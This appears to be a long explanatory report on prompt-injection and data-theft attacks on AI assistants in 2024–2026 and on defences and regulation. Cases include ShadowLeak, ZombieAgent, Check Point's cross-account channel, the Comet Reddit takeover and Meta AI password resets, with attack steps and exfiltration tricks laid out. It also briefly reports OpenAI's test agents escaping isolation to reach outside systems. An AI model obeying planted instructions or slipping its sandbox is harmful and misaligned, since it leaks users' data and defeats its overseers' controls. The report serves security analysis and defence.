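At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025, the AI security firm Zenity presented AgentFlayer, a set of attacks on assistants from several companies. SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation* describes the ChatGPT attack, in which the attacker needed only the victim's email address to share a file containing hidden instructions with her. When she asked ChatGPT to process the file, it searched her Google Drive for API keys and sent them to the attacker. According to Zenity, ChatGPT sent the keys in the URL of an image on Microsoft's Azure storage service, which its URL check accepted.

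Zenity's attack on ChatGPT closely resembles Rehberger's 2023 attack on Bard, but Rehberger took only part of a conversation, whereas ChatGPT's connector let Zenity search the victim's stored files. SecurityWeek describes Zenity's attack as needing no interaction from the victim, but the victim does have to ask the assistant about a file.

Another of the attacks used an MCP connection. Cursor, a programming tool with an AI agent, can use MCP to read tickets in Jira, a system in which companies track faults and requests. Zenity showed that an instruction in a ticket could make Cursor's agent collect credentials and send them to the attacker. Many companies automatically turn customer emails into tickets, and Zenity found hundreds of such set-ups. A stranger's email can therefore reach the agent on a programmer's computer as a ticket that looks like assigned work.

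In a third attack, which required no prior data theft, Zenity planted instructions in a customer case. Einstein, the assistant in Salesforce's customer-records software, processed the case automatically and followed the instructions. It replaced the email address on every case, so the company's messages to its customers would have gone through the attacker's server.

OpenAI and Microsoft patched the flaws in ChatGPT and Copilot Studio. Zenity said that the other vendors had declined to fix theirs, but Salesforce replied that it had fixed the specific problem on 11 July 2025. Google said that it had recently deployed defences against this type of attack and that criminals rarely used the technique.

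### Data that left from OpenAI's servers

ChatGPT's Deep Research mode works through many sources and writes a report. If a user connects Gmail, her inbox can be one of these sources. In September 2025 the security company Radware published ShadowLeak, which used that access as follows:

1. The attacker sends an email with instructions in white text on a white background or in microscopic type.
2. The user later asks Deep Research to analyse her mail.
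3. The agent reads the attacker's message along with the others and collects personal details from them.
4. It encodes the details, adds them to an address on the attacker's server and opens that address.

Radware told the agent to use Base64 as a "security measure". Hackread's *ShadowLeak Exploit Exposed Gmail Data Through ChatGPT Agent* reports that this encoding made the stolen text look harmless and raised the success rate to 100%. That figure comes from Radware's own test, using instructions it had refined for this agent, and does not predict how well a different email would have worked.

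EchoLeak had used the victim's browser to load an image, so her employer could in principle have noticed the request. In ShadowLeak, OpenAI's own servers contacted the attacker. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's Deep Research mode let attackers steal Gmail data with hidden instructions* explains that this put the attack out of reach of a company's firewalls and security programs. The same method could have worked through any of Deep Research's connectors. Besides Gmail, BeyondMachines' *Service side prompt injection exfiltration vulnerability reported in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent* lists Dropbox, GitHub, Outlook, SharePoint and six others. Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI had fixed it by early August.

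OpenAI's fix targeted step 4. ChatGPT now opened a web address only exactly as it had received it and refused to add anything to it, even when explicitly told to. In September, Zvika Babo of Radware reported a way around this rule, called ZombieAgent. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*, the attacker's email supplied a list of prepared addresses, each standing for one letter, digit or space. ChatGPT spelled out the stolen text by opening the matching addresses in turn, without altering any of them. The addresses also carried position numbers so the attacker could put the characters in order.

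The list of addresses can be fairly short. Covering 26 letters, ten digits and a space takes 37 addresses per position, or 370 for ten characters. A six-digit login code takes only 60, of which ChatGPT opens six. OpenAI's rule had limited what the model could write in an address, but the model's choice of address also conveys information. One choice among 37 conveys about 5.2 bits, and an attacker with just two addresses could extract a secret one bit at a time, given enough requests. The rule still had some value, because slower leaks are easier to notice and interrupt, but an email address or a password is short enough to leak quickly.

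Babo also showed how to make the attack persist, so that ChatGPT kept leaking the user's later conversations, and how to spread it to other victims. Greshake and colleagues had demonstrated both on their home-made assistant in 2023. OpenAI patched ZombieAgent on 16 December 2025. OpenAI's Connectors feature moved from beta to general release that month, according to TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover*.

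### Product listings that recruit the assistant

Planted text can also benefit its author even if no data is stolen. A shop, hotel or software company that an assistant consults for a recommendation has an obvious motive to influence the answer. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what such a provider could achieve by controlling only the text attached to its own product. In the paper's threat model, the provider cannot see the user's data, change the product's published facts or give the assistant new permissions.

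The provider's difficulty is that it does not know why a particular user might want its product. The assistant does know, or can find out. The planted text therefore contains general directions that would work for any user:

- **Target control:** keep this product at the centre of the comparison.
- **Private binding:** find what the user needs and connect it to the product's real features.
- **Prospective support:** offer to help with the product afterwards, for example by preparing a checklist for setting it up.

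Each direction is to do something a good assistant might do anyway. The assistant writes a sales pitch tailored to someone the provider knows nothing about, and every statement in it may be true.

The researchers wrote 24 kinds of decision for the test, covering shopping, travel, software and work. Each came with two user profiles and three levels of difficulty, making 144 cases. In every case the assistant could recommend one of three products. The provider's product always met the user's basic requirements, but it could be better than its rivals, about equal or worse. GPT-5 played the assistant, and six other copies or models played the user, who made the final choice. The researchers ran the cases in three existing test environments for assistants that make suggestions unprompted.

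| Environment | Chose the provider's product, neutral text | Chose it, text with all three directions |
|---|---|---|
| PARE | 9.5% | 86.9% |
| TGL | 15.9% | 62.8% |
| ProPerSim | 27.0% | 60.6% |

The share rose for every simulated user in every environment. In PARE, with GPT-5 also playing the user, target control alone raised the share from 11.8% to 43.8%. Adding private binding raised it to 79.9%, but adding the offer of help instead of private binding lowered it to 34.0%. All three directions together raised it to 88.2%.

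A second test suggests that matching the user's needs mattered more than the length of the pitch. Wang and colleagues showed simulated users several versions of 43 fixed proposals. Users accepted 55.8% of those written under target control alone, 60.5% of the same proposals at about twice the length, and 90.7% of the shorter proposals that correctly linked the product to their requirements. They rejected every proposal that described the wrong configuration, however detailed.

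In PARE, the neutral assistant hardly ever used the user's private information when recommending the target product, so some of the attack's advantage there probably came from personalizing the recommendation at all. In ProPerSim, which routinely supplies such information, the advantage was less than half as large. The attack also did more to make users choose a product at all than to divert them from other products. In PARE, GPT-5's simulated users chose a product in 36.1% of cases with neutral text and 89.6% under the full attack.

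In a longer version, the user and the assistant could each send up to five messages about a commitment such as an unpaid duty or a recurring task. The share of conversations in which the assistant promoted the provider's goal rose from 32% to 92%. The share in which the user fully agreed rose only from 8% to 24%, or from two of 25 conversations to six.

All of these users were language models, which may be easier or harder to persuade than people. The researchers tested no defences and used known injection templates rather than looking for the best ones. Their experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens after an assistant accepts injected text than of how often assistants will accept it. Asking the user to confirm a purchase would not prevent this harm, because the attack depends on persuading the user to agree. The user would need to know that the seller had helped to write the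 advice.

### A package service that separate customers shared

ChatGPT sometimes runs code to answer a question. The code runs in a container, an environment that should be isolated from other customers' containers and from the open internet. On 8 September 2026 the security company Check Point published an attack, which it called "coerced insider", that carried Gmail data from one ChatGPT account to another despite this isolation.

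Programs often need ready-made software packages, so OpenAI let the containers fetch them from an internal service built on JFrog Artifactory. Artifactory can attach short notes, called properties, to each stored file. IlSoftware.it's *ChatGPT, un canale nascosto permetteva di sottrarre dati tra account* explains that the credentials in each container allowed it to change some of these properties as well as read them. Check Point wrote a note from one account and read it from another, so two containers that could not contact each other directly could still pass messages. The researchers split longer messages across several notes.

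The theft combined this channel with a planted instruction:

1. The attacker gets an instruction into the victim's ChatGPT session. He might persuade her to paste a prompt, open a conversation that he has shared or use a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that he has configured.
2. The victim asks an ordinary question.
3. Following the instruction, her session checks the agreed note, where the attacker has left a command to read her mail.
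4. ChatGPT reads her connected Gmail account, writes the result into another note and answers her question as usual.
5. The attacker's own ChatGPT account reads the note.

The attack worked only if the instruction had first entered the victim's session, so an attacker could not pick an account at random. The victim then had to send a message, and the attacker could reach her mail only if she had connected Gmail with sufficient permissions. The container also needed write access to a service that other customers' containers could read. These conditions make the attack narrower than ShadowLeak, which required only an email and a question about the inbox. However, the attacker needed no server of his own, and a list of permitted web addresses would not have prevented the theft, because the data never went to an outside address.

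These entry points, like Varonis's links to Copilot, weaken the defence of ranking instructions by their source. A prompt that the victim pastes ranks as the user's own instruction, and a custom GPT's configuration ordinarily ranks higher still, as a developer's instruction.

In Check Point's test, the victim got one clue, a small label in the answer reading "Talked to Gmail", according to Mynavi News' *ChatGPTを悪用して他人のGmailを秘密裏に閲覧、OpenAIが対策を実施* (2026). The label appeared only after ChatGPT had read the mail, so it could help someone investigate the theft but not prevent it. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) recommends OpenAI's "Always ask" setting, which requires the user's approval before a connected app acts.

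OpenAI shut down the Artifactory instance, which closed this channel for all customers. In TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, Check Point warns that other companies' assistants may have the same design. Check Point sells security products, but an internal test that OpenAI described in August 2026 gives its warning some support. In that test, experimental agents used Artifactory to leave each other messages despite their isolation. They then found ways to make Artifactory send requests to the internet for them, and eventually reached systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. IlSoftware.it notes that those agents exploited different flaws, and no outsider had to plant an instruction.

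Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel*, published in March 2026, describes an earlier leak in the same part of ChatGPT. A single malicious prompt could send messages and uploaded files from the code environment to the public internet through a hidden route. Researchers also escaped the sandbox of Microsoft's Copilot twice in 2026. Blocking direct connections is fairly simple, but it is harder to ensure that none of the services an isolated program still needs can carry messages. A package service can carry them if it accepts notes from its readers.

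Unlike most attacks on connectors, this one broke the separation between customers, one of the older security boundaries. Part of the flaw was therefore an ordinary engineering mistake, which can be fixed by ensuring that credentials for fetching packages do not also permit writing.

### Tokens stolen from the companies that store them

An attacker who wants lasting access may prefer to create a new agent rather than trick an existing one. Zenity found that a single link could make OpenAI's Agent Builder create an agent inside a company, with a real employee's access and approvals switched off. The attack, AgentForger, used cross-site request forgery, an old flaw in which a link makes a logged-in user's browser send a request the user did not intend. OpenAI had fixed the flaw by 8 June 2026, according to The Hacker News.

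A thief with stolen tokens needs neither a link nor an agent. The largest known case involved Drift, a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Its owner, Salesloft, stored tokens that let Drift work in its customers' other services, above all Salesforce. Google's threat-intelligence group and Salesloft described the breach in August and September 2025:

1. Between March and June 2025, intruders had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, where they copied some of its code.
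2. They went on to enter Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens of Drift's customers.
3. From 8 August to at least 18 August, they presented the tokens to Salesforce and exported large amounts of data, including customer-support cases and records of accounts and users.
4. They searched the exported text for further credentials, such as passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud services and tokens for Snowflake, a service that stores company data.

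The intruders used valid tokens from an application that Salesforce customers had approved, so they did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce itself. Support records are worth stealing, as in step 4, because customers paste passwords and keys into them when they ask for help. Access to one service can therefore lead to access to several more. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, found 104 of its API tokens in its exposed records and replaced them all.

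Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Google found that the breach was wider than the two companies had first thought. On 9 August, the intruders had also used tokens from Drift's email connector to read a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Google advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as stolen. Its analysts estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. This figure counts companies whose tokens were at risk, some of which may not have lost data.

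Similar incidents followed within months. In November 2025 Salesforce cut off applications made by Gainsight, another company whose software works with customer records, after detecting unusual activity through them. Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce accounts. In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites, traced a breach to Context.ai, an AI company whose product one of Vercel's employees had used. According to Vercel, the attacker used access gained through Context.ai to take over the employee's Google Workspace account, and from there read settings not marked as sensitive in some of Vercel's systems.

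The U × P × E count of attack paths does not include these thefts. A thief with a token needs neither untrusted text for a model to read nor a hidden way to send data out, because the service sends him the data directly. Training the chatbot's model to resist planted instructions, even perfectly, would not have prevented the Drift breach.

Token theft has also done more documented harm. The attacks on ChatGPT's connectors were demonstrations by researchers, whereas criminals carried out the Drift breach against hundreds of companies. Some of this difference may reflect what investigators can see, since Salesforce's logs showed which application made each export, while a theft through ShadowLeak would have left little trace on the victim's side. Even so, a company that worries only about prompt injection is neglecting the method that criminals have used at scale.

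### How many plug-ins hold such access

Many companies are in Salesloft's position. In *Unveiling AI-Driven Web Applications*, Wan, Liu and colleagues counted the plug-ins in five marketplaces for workplace software add-ons.

| Marketplace | All plug-ins | AI plug-ins | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 36,168 | 5,274 | 14.6% |
| Google Workspace | 4,868 | 261 | 5.4% |
| Slack | 2,436 | 160 | 6.6% |
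| Zoom | 2,401 | 239 | 10.0% |
| GitHub | 651 | 236 | 36.3% |
| Total | 46,524 | 6,170 | 13.3% |

Wan and colleagues give a different total for Microsoft elsewhere, about 14,939 plug-ins, which would raise its AI share to 35% and the overall share to 24%. They also count older kinds of machine learning as AI, so many of the 6,170 contain no language model that could follow a planted instruction. This matters less for token theft, because a thief can use a token from a plug-in with or without a language model.

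A few plug-ins account for much of the use. The 261 AI plug-ins for Google Workspace had about 358 million users in total, counting a person once for each plug-in, and a single tool for running code had 75 million. These figures don't show how much a thief could take through each plug-in, which depends on the scopes that users approved. A timer for online forms and a program that reads a whole mailbox each count as one plug-in.

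The marketplaces give buyers limited help telling them apart. Before publishing a plug-in, they mainly review its stated purpose, description and privacy policy, and do not require a thorough security audit. A company may not know which of its plug-ins use AI. Wan and colleagues found that the descriptions of 1,560 of Microsoft's AI plug-ins, nearly 30%, did not mention AI.

User complaints are no substitute for an audit. The researchers examined 1,440 low-rated reviews from Microsoft's and Google's marketplaces and found that only 31 concerned privacy or security, compared with 296 about prices and subscriptions. Users can notice a double charge themselves, but they don't know that a plug-in's maker has lost their tokens until somebody tells them. Some of Drift's customers learned of the loss from Google.

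## Assistants in browsers and operating systems, 2024–2026

A connector gives an assistant access to one service, and the scope of its token limits what the assistant can do there. An agent that operates a browser does not need connectors. It can open any site its user can open, and if the user is already logged in, the site handles the agent's clicks and typing as the user's. Agents built into an operating system can also use programs outside the browser, such as a calendar or an encrypted messenger.

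### Reading two tabs at once

The same-origin policy prevents code on a forum open in one tab from reading the user's bank balance in another. The user herself has always been able to read both tabs and copy text between them, because browsers leave that to her judgement.

A browser agent can read a forum and a bank's website into the same context window and type what it found on one into a page of the other. The same-origin policy doesn't block this because no script crosses from one origin to another. An instruction planted on the forum can therefore reach data that a planted script could not. Instructions are also easier to plant, because websites have long removed code from visitors' comments to prevent cross-site scripting but can hardly remove ordinary English.

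The number of possible attack paths in a browser grows quickly as the user stays logged in to more sites. A social network or webmail site carries strangers' text, holds private data and lets the user send messages, so it counts as a source, a store and an exit. With five such sites, U × P × E is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, and with 20 it is 8,000.

### A Reddit comment and a one-time code

Comet is a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, with an assistant that can operate web pages. Artem Chaikin, an engineer at the rival browser maker Brave, found in July 2025 that a comment on a public forum could take over a Comet user's Perplexity account. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, give the steps:

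1. The attacker posts a comment on Reddit with instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it.
2. The user opens the page and presses Comet's button for summarizing it. Comet passes part of the page to its model without separating it from her request.
3. Following the comment, Comet opens her Perplexity account page and reads her email address.
4. Comet goes to a variant of Perplexity's web address that the browser treats as a different site, where she is not logged in. It starts a login with her email address, and Perplexity sends her a one-time code.
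5. Comet opens Gmail, where she is logged in, and reads the code.
6. Comet replies to the attacker's comment with the email address and the code, and the attacker uses them to log in.

The user did nothing after pressing the button. Perplexity sends the login code to check that whoever is logging in controls the mailbox. Comet controlled the mailbox, so the check worked as designed and still let the attacker into the account. Comet leaked the code in a public reply on Reddit, which looks like normal use of the site and doesn't require the attacker to run a server.

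Perplexity released an initial fix two days after Brave reported the flaw, but Brave found the next day that the fix was incomplete. The flaw appeared to be gone on 13 August, so Brave published its account a week later. Later tests showed that Perplexity had still not fully stopped this kind of attack.

Chaikin and Sahib recommend keeping the page's text apart from the user's request and checking each action the model proposes against that request. They also recommend that the browser ask the user before sensitive actions and keep agentic browsing separate from ordinary browsing, so that nobody enters it by accident. Separating the two kinds of browsing would have helped most in this case, since summarizing a Reddit page requires no access to a mailbox. Brave had a commercial interest in a rival's flaw, but it was developing its own agent and faced the same problem.

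### Later flaws in Atlas and Chrome

Brave later reported similar flaws in other products. According to *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations in ChatGPT Atlas, the browser it released in October 2025. For example, Atlas users can run the agent logged out of their accounts. In this mode, the agent can't reach most of their private data, but it also can't do many of the tasks people want an agent for.

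In December 2025 OpenAI described an attack on Atlas that it had found using a language model trained by trial and error to attack the agent. The attacker sends the user an email containing planted instructions. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent reads the email while looking through the inbox and sends the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. After OpenAI retrained the agent's model on such attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it, the agent warned the user about the email instead. OpenAI also wrote that prompt injection, like scams, would probably never be fully solved. Even a perfect barrier between websites would not have stopped this attack, because it took place entirely inside one mailbox.

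Gemini in Chrome, Google's assistant in a side panel of its browser, had a more conventional flaw. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a security company, found that a browser extension with ordinary permissions could run its own code inside the panel. The flaw was serious because Chrome had given the panel access to the camera, the microphone, local files and screenshots of web pages, and the extension could use all of these. The victim first had to install a malicious extension, but the attack did not depend on manipulating the language model. Google fixed the flaw in January 2026.

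### Chrome's limits on where an agent may go

Google published a design for containing such agents on 8 December 2025, in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). The design assumes that the planner, the Gemini model that reads web pages and decides what to do next, is inherently vulnerable to planted instructions. Chrome therefore surrounds the planner with components that never receive the pages' content.

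One of these parts decides which websites matter for the task. Suppose a user asks the agent to take the ingredients from a recipe and put them in her basket at an online supermarket. The planner proposes the sites it needs, and a gating function sorts them into two sets:

- **Read-only origins** are sites whose content the agent may read, such as the recipe site.
- **Read-writable origins** are sites where it may also click and type, such as the supermarket.

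Chrome withholds content from all other origins, including advertisements and other frames embedded in a permitted page. The planner cannot add a site without the gating function's approval. If the recipe's comments contain an instruction to open the user's mailbox, the gating function should refuse, because shopping for ingredients does not require access to email. The same check would have stopped the attack on Comet at step 3. A task confined to two sites has at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 attack paths, however many accounts the user is logged in to.

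The other part, the User Alignment Critic, is a separate model that checks each action before Chrome carries it out. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered page content, so text on a web page cannot reach it directly. If the action does not serve the user's stated goal, the critic vetoes it and has the planner try something else. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the planner but says that approving or rejecting an action is a simpler job.

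Chrome also restricts the addresses that the model generates to known, public ones, which would prevent it from adding stolen text to the end of an address. ZombieAgent got around a similar rule in ChatGPT by choosing among addresses prepared in advance. In Chrome, the attacker's site would also have to pass the relevance check. This makes the trick harder, but it could still work if the task already involves a site the attacker controls. Chrome's other defenses include scanning each page for planted instructions and asking for the user's approval before purchases and other consequential steps.

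This is a considerable improvement on trusting a single model, because an attacker has to influence parts of the system that do not read his text. It still leaves several gaps:

- The boundaries follow websites rather than authors. Gmail is one origin, although it holds both the user's private mail and strangers' messages, so an attack like the one on Atlas would not leave the permitted set. Only the critic or a request for approval could stop it.
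- Some tasks need a mailbox and the open web together. If a user asks the agent to book the hotel that a colleague recommended by email, both belong in the permitted set.
- A false statement can lead to an action that looks right. If a page lies about which of two products meets the user's needs, the critic sees a purchase that she asked for.
- The gating function and the critic make judgements, and they can be wrong. Parker gives no error rates for either.

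The first release was also simpler than the design, tracking only the read-writable set. Google planned to adjust the system after seeing how it affected real tasks. Google has since applied the design to Chrome auto browse, which carries out multi-step tasks. Google Cloud describes the same critic and restriction to relevant origins as the core of that feature's protection. Google offers outsiders up to $20,000 for breaking the boundaries, and their attempts should provide better evidence of security than the design alone.

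### Windows Recall

In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a feature for new Windows computers that saves an image of the screen every few seconds and makes the text in it searchable. A user can describe a document or web page she half remembers, and Recall finds when it was on her screen. Because Recall records the screen, it can collect text from all the programs a person uses, even if those programs are otherwise kept separate.

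The preview of Microsoft's Recall stored its screenshots only on the user's computer, but security researchers soon found that it kept the text extracted from them in an unencrypted database in the user's folder. One of the researchers, Alexander Hagenah, published a small program that copied the database. Malicious software running under the user's account could have done the same, obtaining a record of what the user had recently read on screen, including messages since deleted.

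Microsoft postponed the launch of Recall in June 2024 and presented a new design in September. Recall now stays off unless the user turns it on. Windows encrypts the screenshots with keys tied to the computer's security chip, and decrypts them only in a protected area of memory that other programs cannot read. Users have to confirm their identity, usually with their face or a fingerprint, before searching the screenshots. A filter is meant to leave out passwords and card numbers, but a test by Tom's Hardware in December 2024 found that Recall still saved some of these. Microsoft released the feature widely in April 2025.

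The redesign of Recall mostly protects its archive from other programs. It does much less to limit what goes into the archive, and people who write to a Recall user can't control whether their messages are saved. If the user receives a message set to disappear after an hour, Recall may keep a picture of it for months.

### Signal's objection

Recall only records the screen, but other products can also operate the computer. In October 2024, Anthropic released a test version of "computer use", in which its Claude model processes screenshots and responds with mouse movements and keystrokes. Google gave Gemini similar abilities on Apple's computers in November 2026. Gemini handles clicks, menus and forms in an isolated window while the user does something else, according to MacRumors.

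At a conference in March 2025, Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, which makes the encrypted messenger Signal, described an agent that finds a concert, buys the tickets, enters the date in a calendar and tells the user's friends. The agent would need access to the user's browser, payment card, calendar and messaging app. Whittaker compared such access to root permission, the unrestricted control that operating systems reserve for administrators, and expected much of the data to go to a company's servers for processing. She warned that this would break the "blood-brain barrier" between apps and the operating system.

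Phones in particular rely on keeping apps separate. The operating system gives each app its own storage and prevents other apps from reading it, so a malicious game cannot open the user's messages. Encryption protects a Signal message between phones, but the receiving phone has to decrypt the message to display it. An agent that reads the screen therefore gets the text without breaking any encryption. This also exposes the sender, even if she would never use such an agent.

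In May 2025 Signal made screenshots of its Windows app come out blank to keep messages out of Microsoft's Recall. It used a flag that Microsoft had provided for copyrighted films, and complained that Microsoft had left it no better option. The flag interferes with some software for blind users, which is one reason Signal wants operating systems to give developers a proper way to exclude their apps from features like Recall.

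The comparison with root permission is too strong for some current products. Microsoft's experimental agents for Windows run under their own accounts, so Windows can give them less access than their users have. But Whittaker's argument does not depend on root permission. An agent allowed to read Signal's window and use a browser can carry text from one to the other, as Comet carried a code from Gmail to Reddit. Microsoft warns that text in a document or on the screen could override its agents' instructions.

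### What system-level access is for

The case for such access is that ordinary tasks involve several apps. To move a meeting, an assistant may have to read an email, check a calendar and send a reply. It can do this through functions that app developers choose to offer, but many apps offer none. An agent that imitates taps and typing can also use apps without such functions. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* gives the example of an assistant that opens a shopping-list app in the background, reads the list and orders every item on it through a supermarket's app.

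Deep access to a phone can sometimes help privacy. An assistant whose model runs on the phone can search the data stored there without sending the user's mailbox to a remote server, but it can still follow instructions planted by an attacker.

Signal and the makers of agents differ most clearly over whose permission an agent should need. Android lets apps offer functions to assistants, and both the app and the user choose what to share. The Commission's description of screen automation mentions only the user's consent. A user may reasonably feel entitled to have software read what she can read herself, but her correspondents and the app's developer may have counted on her being the only one to read it.

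### Europe's order to open Android

Until 2026, these arguments were mainly about whether an assistant should have such access at all. The European Union then raised the question of which companies' assistants should have it. Its Digital Markets Act requires the largest platform companies ("gatekeepers") to let rivals use operating-system features on the same terms as their own services. On 16 July 2026, after proceedings that began in January, the European Commission specified what Google must do for AI assistants on Android.

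The Commission argues that assistants are becoming a main way of using a phone, and that Android reserves many of the most useful functions almost entirely for Gemini. About 60% of mobile users in the EU have Android devices. The economic research institute Bruegel (2026) adds that people generally carry only one phone, so a company without full access to that phone cannot reach its owner another way. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, puts Google's and Apple's combined share of handsets in the EU at over 99%.

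The decision covers 11 features. Google may require assistants to obtain a certificate before using five of them (The Hacker News, *E.U. Orders Google to Open Android Mic, Camera and Screen*, 2026).

| Feature | What an assistant can do with it | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| App data stored on the device | Search data that apps have agreed to share | Google may require it |
| Context-aware intelligence | Offer suggestions unprompted | Google may require it |
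| Structured integration | Use functions inside apps, such as drafting mail in Gmail | Google may require it |
| Screen automation | Operate other apps by imitating taps and typing | Google may require it |
| System integration | Change settings, read notifications, take screenshots | Google may require it |
| Ambient data | Receive continuous input from microphone, camera, screen and location | Not allowed |
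| Hotword detection | Respond to a spoken word, even with the display off | Not allowed |
| Long press of the home button | Start when the user holds the button | Not allowed |
| Google's on-device models | Run requests on models already on the phone | Not allowed |
| Other on-device models | Install and share its own models | Not allowed |
| Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | Not allowed |

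Google has to accept certificates from approved independent certifiers as well as issuing its own. It cannot revoke their certificates, but it can withdraw its approval of a certifier. This is milder than the Commission's first proposal. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) notes that the April 2026 draft had ruled out much of the discretion that certification now restores to Google.

### Google's security objection

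In August, two of Android's security executives criticized the decision in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026). They argue that the decision gives unvetted apps continuous background access to microphones and screens, which is exactly what malware developers want. They object to letting users waive certification for an app of their choice, since scammers are good at talking people through such steps. They also want Google and the phone makers to keep the power to suspend or revoke any agent's certificate, because those companies have the data to notice an attack.

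Twelve outside experts signed in support of closer consultation with security specialists. Several work for testing and certification companies, which have expertise in the subject but also a commercial interest in it. Many of the post's figures, such as $442 billion lost worldwide in a year, cover phone and email scams in general and do not measure what assistants add to the problem.

The strongest part of Google's objection is its point about ambient data. The Commission applied certification mainly to features that let an assistant act in other apps or search their data. That makes sense for preventing unwanted actions, but data can be stolen without those features. An app that continuously reads the screen sees both private messages and text from strangers, and Android lets almost any app connect to the internet. Those are the three parts of Willison's "lethal trifecta", and none of the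 features involved would need a certificate. A badly built assistant, even from an honest developer, could therefore leak data if its model followed an instruction on the screen.

The decision provides some protection. Users have to consent, Google may still require encryption and isolate the app from others, and it can ask the Commission to move a feature onto the restricted list if it shows good cause. But rivals will get the same consent prompts as Google's own services, and these are lighter than the ones Android now shows for other companies' apps. In principle, Google could instead treat them equally by making Gemini ask for consent as often as its rivals do.

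Google's argument is weaker where it relies on vetting by the platform's owner. Vetting can keep out a dishonest company, but an honest company's model can still follow planted instructions. Gemini had deep access to Google Calendar when Miggo's invitation made it disclose private meetings. Bologa (2026), in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door*, therefore wants regulators to examine an incumbent's safeguards for its own assistant when they consider its objections to other assistants. Under the published measures, Google's services must meet the same certification conditions as everyone else's. Bologa also wants independent experts to test whether scammers could exploit the option to waive certification.

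Apple left its new Siri AI out of the EU release of iOS 27, saying EU law would force it to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access to a user's device". MacRumors' *EU Orders Google to Give Rival AI Apps the Same Android Access* (2026) reports that Apple had proposed an intermediary, called a Trusted System Agent, to let other companies' assistants safely use the same functions as Siri. Apple says regulators rejected all its proposals. The European Commission says Apple failed to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards and instead asked for a blanket exemption.

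### The position in December 2026

On 29 September 2026, Google appealed to the EU's General Court against the Android decision and a companion decision that obliges it to share anonymised search data with rival search engines and chatbots from January 2027. Google also asked the court to suspend obligations until it rules, and its spokesperson cited the privacy risks of sharing search data, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026). The law firm Macfarlanes understood from public reports that the request concerned only the search data, and noted that EU courts had never suspended a requirement of the Digital Markets Act (*The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper*, 2026).

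The Android appeal was still pending in early December, and the timetable for opening the features remained in place. Google must publish draft terms for certification by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. Each assessment may take at most four weeks. Google must release the features in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest, but it has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time.

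## Assistants inside social and messaging platforms, 2025–2026

The company that runs a social network controls who owns which account, which posts carry the platform's name and how private messages travel. It can give any of these powers to its own assistant. Meta let an assistant help people regain access to locked Instagram accounts, X gave its chatbot Grok an account that answers questions publicly, and WhatsApp, which Meta owns, added AI summaries to encrypted chats.

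### An assistant that could reset passwords

People who lost a Facebook or Instagram account often could not reach a human employee. Meta began testing an AI support assistant on Facebook in December 2025. *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (Meta, 2025) reported that changes to the company's recovery process had increased the success rate for recovering hacked accounts by more than 30% in relative terms that year in the US and Canada. Meta released the assistant widely in March 2026. According to Meta (2026), it could reset passwords and change privacy and profile settings, at first on Facebook and later on Instagram. In some cases it also helped people who could not log in, so it had to take requests from people who had not yet proved their identity.

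Krebs on Security (2026) describes how attackers used this, based on a video that pro-Iranian hackers posted on Telegram:

1. The attacker uses a VPN, a service that disguises where a connection comes from, to appear to be near the target's home town.
2. He requests a password reset for the target's account and chooses to chat with the assistant.
3. He asks the assistant to link the account to a new email address, which is his own.
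4. The assistant sends a one-time code to that address.
5. With the code he sets a new password.

Attackers needed no skill to word their requests to Meta AI. 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* describes a video in which the attacker typed little more than a username, an email address and a thank-you. At the end of May, hackers defaced the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Others stole accounts with very short usernames, which can sell for six figures.

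Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the system should have compared the address the attacker supplied with the one on the account and refused the request if they differed. Because of a bug, it sent the reset link anyway. The code in step 4 therefore proved only that the attacker could read mail at the address he had supplied. The attack on Comet, by contrast, required getting a code from the account owner's mailbox.

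| Check | What it should establish | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Location | The request comes from a place the owner normally uses | The attacker used a VPN |
| Emailed code | The person asking controls the owner's mailbox | The code went to the attacker's mailbox |
| Selfie video, in some cases | The person asking has the owner's face | Attackers reportedly made videos from public photos with AI |
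| Two-factor authentication | The person logging in also has the owner's phone or another second proof | It blocked the login, according to Meta |

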